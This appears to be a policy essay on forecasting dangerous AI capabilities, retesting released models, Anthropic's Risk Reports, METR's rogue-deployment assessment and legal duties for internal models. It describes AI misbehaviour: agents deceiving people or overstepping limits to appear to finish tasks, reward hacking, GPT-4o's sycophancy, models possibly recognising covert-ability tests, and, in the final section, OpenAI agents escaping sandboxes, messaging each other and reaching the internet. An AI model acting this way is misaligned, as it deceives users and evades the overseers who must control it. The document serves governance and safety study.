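These forecasts are good, but they predict scores on held-out mathematics problems of the same kind as those in training, and in one experiment on both mathematics and code. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, results on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising. They could also fit the curve only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because the earliest results made the fits less stable.

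Abilities outside the training material are much harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Curves fitted to early results were also more reliable for some training data and test domains than for others. A developer therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning on code will affect a new model's biology skills the way it affected the last one's.

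Duan compared 18 trained versions of two small base models on up to 1,532 individual competition mathematics problems, concentrating on those the base models solved less than about 10% of the time. Statistics available before training, such as the success rate of the base model or of a larger one, explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for the other. They explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, which is easier to forecast because it partly reflects what the base model could already do.

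Gains in another trained version of the same base model predicted a new run's gains better than all the earlier statistics combined. The rank correlations were 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the statistics. Between the two base models, the correlation was only 0.25. A previous base model may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks will improve when a developer trains a new one, even if the average gain is predictable.

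A developer without an earlier version can make a small one. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) trains a model briefly on a small random sample of tasks and uses it as a stand-in for a later stage of full training. The stand-in's results had a rank correlation of 0.876 with the rewards late in full training. To test for a dangerous capability, the developer could briefly train a copy of the checkpoint on harmless tasks that require similar skills, then run the full tests on the copy.

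The training curve itself is less useful. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods could predict the rest of 682 real training runs from the first 20%. For smooth loss curves, the best language model's typical error was 34% of the error from assuming no further change, but for reinforcement-learning rewards it was 57%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

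Even a perfect forecast of the reward might not show what the model can do. *What Broke & Why* warns that reward can rise while accuracy falls, because the model learns to exploit the scoring, and that reward can lag real ability by 50 to 100 training steps. The runs by Cheng and colleagues lasted only 200 steps, so such a lag could hide progress for a quarter to half of a run. Developers therefore need separate tests of ability during reinforcement learning as well as before it.

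Plans for the rest of a training run are also useful evidence. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a change to the training code took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Two language models given a description of the change ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while choosing the current leader was right 46% of the time. People who forecast a model's dangerous capabilities should therefore know about planned changes to its data, tools and training methods.

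### From the last tested snapshot to the released model

Full tests can take weeks, and developers often keep changing a model while the tests are under way. The Forum reports that some were exploring whether they could avoid starting again by fully testing a late snapshot and then using automated measurements to check that later changes stayed within acceptable limits. But in April 2025 it warned that these techniques were "not yet reliable", and said developers therefore made conservative assumptions about how much a model's abilities might change between later snapshots.

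Later research on checkpoints supports this caution. The developer can use the last tested snapshot as a reference model and compare the final model with it on benchmarks. But a final round of reinforcement learning might add an ability that the benchmarks do not cover, and ruling out even a moderate gain takes hundreds of tasks. Repeating the most relevant full tests may be quicker.

Anthropic reported the highest scores across its snapshots of Claude Opus 5. Those scores do not show how much the snapshots differed, or whether the model was still improving when testing stopped. Publishing each snapshot's scores with their dates would let outsiders judge how much a late change could matter.

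### Early warning and false reassurance

A high score early in training is more informative than a low one. If a checkpoint can already carry out most of a cyberattack, the developer has good reason to strengthen security at once, provided the test questions did not leak into the training data. If the checkpoint fails, it may only need a little more training, so a low score is weak evidence that the finished model will lack the ability.

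In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain what a developer must assume before treating a low early score as reassuring. Testers look for precursors, simpler abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The developer must be right that the dangerous ability requires these precursors, that its tests would detect them, and that they appear early enough in training for it to act before the dangerous ability emerges. It must also track everything that could speed up progress, including better data and algorithms.

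Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody can rigorously justify the assumption about the gap, because no method predicts how large the gap is, or even whether it exists. They add that forecasters of dangerous capabilities have no track record and may not see enough generations of models to build one before the models become dangerous. The accurate forecasts by Ruan's and Khatri's teams weaken this objection for ordinary tasks, but do little to answer it for abilities that appear outside the training material.

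The objection is strongest for models that might act on their own, because they may use methods that no tester considered or deliberately do badly on the test. In cases of misuse, testers can have an advantage over attackers, for example by fine-tuning a model that outsiders can reach only through a monitored service. They lose this advantage if somebody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer relies on tests without justifying its assumptions, but they still think the tests are probably worth running.

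Expert review and trials with human participants account for most of the work of early testing, while measuring perplexity, running automated benchmarks and brief fine-tuning add little by comparison. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms, which might lead a company to pause a training run unnecessarily, but a quick repeat on new tasks would rule out most of them.

The Forum points out that early results also give developers more time to plan safeguards and may reduce the total amount of testing. There is therefore a strong case for brief fine-tuning at several checkpoints, and for running full tests when either the score or the upper end of the forecast comes within the safety buffer. A low forecast should not replace the tests before internal use and release.

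A test of the finished model can miss capabilities of earlier checkpoints, which may be stronger in a particular domain. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics made both of their models worse at some other tasks. If a developer keeps an earlier checkpoint, a thief could steal it. The developer should therefore protect old checkpoints according to the highest score any of them reached, or delete those it no longer needs.

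## 2023 to 2026: testing again after release

What people can do with a released model changes over time, even if its weights never do. A test result describes a model together with the prompts, tools, computing budget and safeguards that the testers used, and it can go out of date when any of these changes. Users find better prompts, programmers write better software for running models as agents, and cheaper computation lets people run a model longer on each problem. The developer may also relax a safeguard or connect the model to something new. Another company's release can also make a result out of date, if somebody can combine the two models.

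Low scores go out of date more easily than high ones. The same weights can still do whatever they did when tested, but somebody may later find a way to make the model succeed at a task it failed. For example, a model that failed to write working attacks in March might be able to write them by September.

### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a finished model can improve. The researchers reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting, agent software and choosing the best of many answers. To compare these techniques, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with *C* units of computation scores 40%, and a new technique raises this to 50%. If a model would need *C*′ units to reach 50% without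 the technique, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The improvement was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to an increase of more than 9 times on many benchmarks, and required no training. Most of the techniques were equivalent to an increase of more than 5 times, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, though some techniques needed about 100 times as much computation for each answer.

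Anthropic's first policy aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute. A 5x gain made without training a new model would use up most of that buffer, and a 20x gain would far exceed it. But these gains are not equivalent to gains from more training. Five times as much training improves a model at most things, whereas giving it a calculator, for example, helps it only with arithmetic.

The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques did well. A large figure can mean that extra training does little to raise scores on a particular test. Gains probably overlap, so two techniques worth 5x each may be worth much less than 25x together. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into ordinary training, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much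 improvement remains.

Davidson and colleagues wanted the safety buffer to allow for techniques not yet invented, but thought it could be smaller if the developer monitors how people use the model and can cut off risky uses.

### One model with different budgets

More recent measurements concern how long a model is allowed to work. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the length of hacking task that a model can complete in 80% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with 50 million.

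The larger budget increased task length sixfold with no change to the weights. AISI had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that task length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, new models would take about a year to produce the same increase.

For frontier models, AISI estimates that the same change in budget raises task length from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because the longest task in AISI's set in May 2026 was 12 hours.

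The earlier calculation of safety buffers assumed that tests understate task length by a factor of 1.5. If the factor is six and task length doubles every four months, a developer that tests every three months needs a buffer of 11x instead of 2.8x. For a danger level of 40 hours, the alarm would have to go off at 3.6 hours instead of 14.5. Testing with the larger budget from the start would avoid most of this increase in the buffer.

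Testing again after release would not cost much, at least for automated tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500, which many attackers could also afford.

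The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a model given $1 of computation per attempt succeeds 2% of the time, so each success costs $50. With $5 per attempt, it succeeds 20% of the time, and a success costs $25. With $10, it succeeds 30% of the time, and a success costs about $33. The $5 budget therefore gives the lowest cost per success. If the price of computation halves, that cost falls to $12.50, and some people may be able to afford an attack that was previously too expensive for them.

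A larger token budget raises scores on some tests but not others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They allowed far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when a model ran out of room for it, and let the model submit answers repeatedly. In some runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in others only that it had been saved. Scores on hacking, advanced mathematics, difficult academic questions and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, AISI reports that every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

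AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. By contrast, someone following a model's laboratory advice may wait days to find out whether it worked. As computation gets cheaper, the results of hacking tests are therefore likely to become outdated sooner than those of biology tests, though better tools could still make a biology result outdated.

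These experiments varied the token budget within a single study. They show how much a score depends on the test conditions, but not how quickly outsiders will find better ones. Scores can also keep rising past 50 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated networks when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would show whether a model had stopped improving by the end of the test.

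### What should trigger another test

The right trigger depends on what has changed.

| What has changed | Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Only what outsiders know or can afford | A fixed interval, or sooner after a major new technique or a large fall in price | The same weights with the best current methods |
| The weights, under the same product name | Every update, before users get it | The updated model against the last one fully tested |
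| Tools, permissions or safeguards | The decision to make the change, before it takes effect | The domains that the change affects |

If the model is unchanged, there is no launch to prompt new tests, and outside progress is often gradual. Testing on a fixed schedule therefore works well, and the developer can time the tests to a regular company-wide risk report. In a tiered system, the quick test could be a set of harmless tasks run with the best public agent software.

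When a developer changes a model's weights or permissions, it should test the model again without waiting for the next scheduled test. Davidson and colleagues mention a research project that connected a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. Testing the model's written chemistry answers would reveal little about what it could do with that equipment. A developer offering such a combination should test it before giving customers access, but need not repeat its hacking tests. If the developer only relaxes a filter, the model's underlying ability is the same, so the test should measure what the public can now obtain from it.

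The EU's Code of Practice, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, also lets signatories use computation per answer to define a trigger for lighter tests. They must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for a model's safety would no longer hold. A developer could state, for example, that its hacking result applies only if the model uses at most 50 million tokens per task and customers don't fine-tune it, so that anyone could tell when the result no longer applied.

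### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

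The fault was in the model's behaviour, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI's capability tests missed a dangerous ability. The problem was what the launch tests covered, not when OpenAI ran them. OpenAI evaluated the finished update before launch, but none of those tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The case also shows that the model behind a product name can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not announce this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside evaluator who had tested GPT-4o in March would not have known that the result might no longer apply. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. A dated version number for each set of weights would also let evaluators say exactly which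 model they tested.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU Code requires the full risk process before a "significant update" of an existing model. The GPT-4o case suggests that developers can misjudge which updates are significant. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem, and abilities could combine in the same way.

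### What real use can show

OpenAI learned something from two days of public use that its tests had not shown. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and no test team can match the variety of their requests. The Frontier Model Forum expects that observing released models will provide evidence about their abilities and how well safeguards work. Developers can also look beyond their own logs. The EU Code suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels, payments for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs that the model has been used.

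Excessive flattery is easy to notice because it appears in ordinary conversations, but attempts to build a weapon are rare, and the people making them try to hide. If one in 100 million of ChatGPT's users were trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, that would be five people. A trial with 1% of users would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

A single confirmed attack can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but waiting for that proof means failing to prevent the attack. The absence of attacks proves very little, because people with the necessary skill may not have tried, safeguards may have stopped them, or they may have succeeded without the developer noticing. Developers can see from logs what advice a model gave, but usually not whether it worked in a laboratory.

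Deliberate tests can fill some of these gaps. To support monitoring after release, signatories to the EU Code agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of a model for each risk, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt. Evaluators can then attempt dangerous tasks without waiting for a criminal to try them. Developers normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Reports of real use can help evaluators decide what to try, and their tests can measure what the safeguards prevent.

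### Models whose weights are public

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after a bad test result, but it cannot recall published weights, which anyone can fine-tune to remove refusals or run without monitoring. Under the EU Code, a developer's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it publishes them.

An ordinary test can make a model look safer than it is if the model's safeguards can be removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates the effect of removing them. It multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model answers by the share of related harmless questions it gets right. For example, if a model answers 10% of the dangerous questions and gets 50% of the harmless ones right, its score is 5%. If fine-tuning makes it answer 90% of the dangerous questions, its score rises to 45%, a gap of 40 points. For a larger model that gets 80% of the harmless questions right, the same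 fine-tuning effect would raise the score from 8% to 72%, a gap of 64 points.

The gap widened with model size in both families tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Two families are too few to establish a general pattern, and neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. The measure may also overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

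Retesting an open-weight model is still useful. If it turns out to be better at hacking than people thought, software companies can hurry to fix the flaws it can find, and governments can prepare for more attacks. The developer can consider the result before publishing a successor's weights. The result may also affect other companies' duties, because the EU Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model.

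Later tests can't undo a release, so the most important test has to come before it. A hosted model needs a safety buffer that will last until the next test, but an open-weight model's buffer has to cover everything people may later learn to do with it. Davidson and colleagues left open whether such gains in capability have a limit. A developer can learn more by first offering the model as a monitored service, which the EU Code lists as a possible safeguard. It could then test a fine-tuned copy that doesn't refuse requests, using the best methods users and researchers have found by then, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

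## 2026: assessments by calendar that include unreleased models

Retesting after release does not cover models that are never released. Some risks also depend less on any single model than on how a company uses its models, including how much research it delegates to them, which systems they can access, and how closely staff monitor them. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing regular reports that cover both its public models and its riskiest internal ones. METR, which had warned in 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, assessed the internal use of AI at four companies at once.

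### Anthropic's policy from February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the threats Anthropic considers, its evidence about each model, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic still issues a system card with each major release.

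The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust need to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. A Risk Report is therefore more like a regular audit of the company than a test that each model must pass.

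Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic must include:

- every model that is public on the coverage date
- any model in internal use on that date, if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those in an earlier report.

The internal models always include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

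Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of any new public model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. In the next Risk Report, it must also discuss whether its decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable, given what it has since learned.

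The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be well after staff begin using the model. The policy sets no deadline for that determination.

The rule for internal models has also become narrower. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy applied it to all the dangers for which the company sets thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 applies it only to misalignment and automated research. An internal model that was much better than its predecessors at designing pathogens, but no more dangerous in those two respects, would no longer have to appear in a report. Anthropic's changelog does not explain the change. One possible reason is that few people have access to an internal model and could misuse it. However, a thief who stole its weights would get the same help with pathogens as from a public model.

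Anthropic may analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, if it justifies the grouping. This works well if the models are similar in the ability relevant to the risk being assessed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have similar general ability but differ widely at exploiting vulnerabilities, so a developer needs to group models separately for each risk.

### The August 2026 report and "Model 2"

The strongest model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was Claude Opus 4.6. The company announced Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 before its second report. That report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap between the two dates was the full 30 days that the policy allows.

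The 186-page August report discusses two internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that "Model 1" is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. "Model 2" is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing its broader AI development.

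The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general index, it is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it did not need them. If so, the general index is a poor guide to the risk from this model, because the company would use it most for research.

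A model that stays internal never gets a launch system card, so the public learned about Model 2 through a scheduled report. The report still gives only a partial view, since its core threats do not include cyberattacks, an omission Mowshowitz finds odd. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in the system cards of released models, but its policy does not require a public assessment of an internal model's cyber abilities.

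The report's main threats are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. As *The August 2026 Risk Report*'s readers on the forum LessWrong noted, Anthropic set out only the first as a formal argument; *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) works through it. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. It then breaks each part down further:

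risk = Σ (*P*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the probability that the *i*-th kind of misalignment occurs, *H*ᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and *U*ᵢ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

One argument covers all the current models, including Model 2. Anthropic claims that these models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that known misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and that misalignment affecting behaviour widely would probably have been found. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Together, these claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it was less certain than before.

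The claim about covert ability matters most, and Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims depend on it. The evidence is that models do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and concealed actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise those tests. He agrees that unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely, provided that Model 2 resembles other Claude models in this respect. Any argument that covers several models has to assume they are alike in the relevant respect, and the newest model usually has the shortest track record to support that assumption.

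Anthropic's rating for automated research was "low", with less conviction than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between the models. Another LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), adds that capabilities were growing faster than linearly, but that the speedup was less than the doubling of earlier progress that Anthropic's threshold requires.

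Anthropic had revised that threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. The April version compared progress with the rate expected without significant help from AI. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year on some index and would have gained only 7 without AI. Under the April wording, this would count as a doubling. Under the July wording, it would not cross the threshold if 15 points a year is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but the timing makes the two reports harder to compare. Mowshowitz thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a threshold when a model may be about to reach it.

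The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded its earlier verdict, though it still rated the risk no higher than "low". No test of a model's abilities would have found this problem, because it lay in how the company ran its safeguards, and the February report missed it too. The policy requires Anthropic to track departures from the safeguards it has described and generally to disclose them in the next report, so a regular schedule at least sets a time for disclosing such mistakes.

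### METR's assessment of four companies

A company that writes its own Risk Report chooses what to test and what to disclose. METR, an outside organisation, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

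The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. The work then proceeded as follows:

1. METR prepared a private report for each company.
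2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote one public report on all four.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. It made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

METR published the result on 19 May. It organised its evidence by means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

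On agents' means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. The tasks ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and anticipating what an adversary would do.

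On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning is likely to work. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied.

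METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends heavily on what the agents could not yet do, so it will not hold for long. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It published its assessment 64 days after the assessment window closed. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown about 1.4x in that time.

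METR also discloses that any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to encourage comparisons between companies. The findings therefore describe the four companies as a group, and readers might not notice if one had much weaker monitoring than the rest.

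METR says it depends on good relationships with the companies. A company that dislikes a voluntary assessment can decline the next one, so the assessor has a reason to be gentle. Still, METR had more access and editorial independence than in its earlier work with developers, some of whom could review and approve evaluation reports. Outsiders also learn something from the report about unreleased models, which they could not have tested themselves.

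METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. On its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, about six months after the first. The same page introduces a proposal for how developers could work with METR to give the public better evidence. It has three parts:

- **Alignment:** analyse the developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
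- **Control:** analyse whether internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration of AI research:** analyse how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

Ordinary capability tests help with the second and third parts but cannot settle them, because the answers also depend on how the developer monitors and uses its models. The alignment part addresses a weakness in incident records. If a developer trains a model not to do what its monitors catch, recorded incidents may fall because the model has become safer or because it has become harder to catch.

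If internal AI cuts the doubling time of task length from four months to two, task length grows 8x over a six-month interval instead of 2.8x. The company would then have to assess itself every three months to keep growth between assessments at 2.8x.

### Legal duties on internal models

Anthropic and METR's partners took part voluntarily. The law now also requires some reporting on internal use, though the duties are loose. Delaney and colleagues compare the EU's Code of Practice with California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

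The two American laws have almost identical wording. Both require developers of frontier models to publish a framework, redacted where necessary, that covers risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) explains that developers must also send confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from that use.

The position in Europe is less clear. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing and using them, but it does not state explicitly whether this includes internal use. The Code does discuss risks from internal use.

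| Rule | Timing | Main gap for internal models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Quarterly reports | Developers have wide discretion over the contents |
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests at trigger points that the developer sets, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market | A model that stays internal may never reach the deadline for the full assessment |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | The company decides when a model qualifies, and weapons risks alone do not count |

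A quarterly report can easily miss the period when a model is used only internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If reports come every 91 days and a 42-day period of internal use starts at a random point in that cycle, there is a 54% chance that no report falls within it. With reports every six months, the chance is 77%.

Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer write a new report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report include an argument for why the deployment is safe. They suggest the report can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. When no model scores highest on every test, that model may be different for different risks, so the developer may need to cover more than one.

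Outsiders also have few ways to check what a developer reports. SB 53 does not directly require third-party evaluation, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a report's accuracy is hard to confirm without access to the models and the company's systems. The paper says developers have only weak incentives to mislead, and points to METR's exercise as a way to verify companies' claims. It also suggests that developers base their public disclosures on the confidential quarterly reports, with sensitive parts removed. That would limit the extra work, though the paper does not estimate how much time and staff the work would take.

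### What a calendar gains and what it can miss

The best argument for a calendar is that assessments don't depend on a release, so they can cover a model like Model 2. A calendar also separates the assessment from the pressure of a launch. Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards, and it introduced the coverage date so that authors would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. For misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public launch. METR found that because its first exercise was broad, it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

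The main objection is that a powerful model can arrive just after a report. If staff start using a model the day after the coverage date, Anthropic publishes the current report 30 days later without it, and the next one may follow six months after that. The model could therefore be in use for seven months before a Risk Report covers it. The table shows how much task length would grow over the longest such delay under each interval.

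| Rule | Longest wait | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every three months | 4 months | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| Report every six months | 7 months | 3.4x | 2.0x |
| Separate analysis within 30 days | 1 month after the determination | 1.2x | 1.1x |

The separate analyses are meant to close this gap, and Anthropic needed one almost at once. Its staff gained access to Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect, and the February report had covered no model as capable. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model. Without this update, readers would have had to wait until August for a Risk Report that covered the largest jump in ability of that period.

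The update still came 42 days after internal use began, which is consistent with a 30-day deadline if Anthropic made its determination on or after 8 March. Outsiders saw no analysis until the announcement. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document to say that its testers had examined one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Such small corrections are a minor drawback of publishing quickly, though they suggest why a company would also want a slower, fuller report.

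Outside review takes even longer. Anthropic's policy requires it only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz says it did not for the August report.

METR has reviewed parts of both reports anyway. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the rigour of the argument. The first version of that review appeared on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced a much stronger model. METR's *Updates* page dates its reviews of the August report to 20 October for misalignment and 5 November for automated research, 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Anthropic could publish its next report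 as early as 14 November, so the later review might be current for only nine days. Anthropic says it will try to get drafts to reviewers before publication, and they could then influence the decisions that the report is meant to explain.

A separate analysis also depends on the developer noticing that a model is significantly riskier, and the developer needs tests to notice this. Scheduled assessments therefore cannot replace quick tests before internal use. If a developer skips those tests, the 30-day period may not start until staff happen to discover what the model can do. Counting the 30 days from first internal use would remove the uncertainty about when the period starts.

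## Summer and autumn 2026: incidents during training and testing

Rules that count from a model's first internal use assume that the model can do little harm before then. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing the models' hacking ability. OpenAI later found that the first signs of trouble had appeared during its training runs.

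### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. In many of these, OpenAI meant the agents to have no access to the internet or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for others in a shared internal service on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet through the same service on 26 May. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not realise what it meant.

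On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

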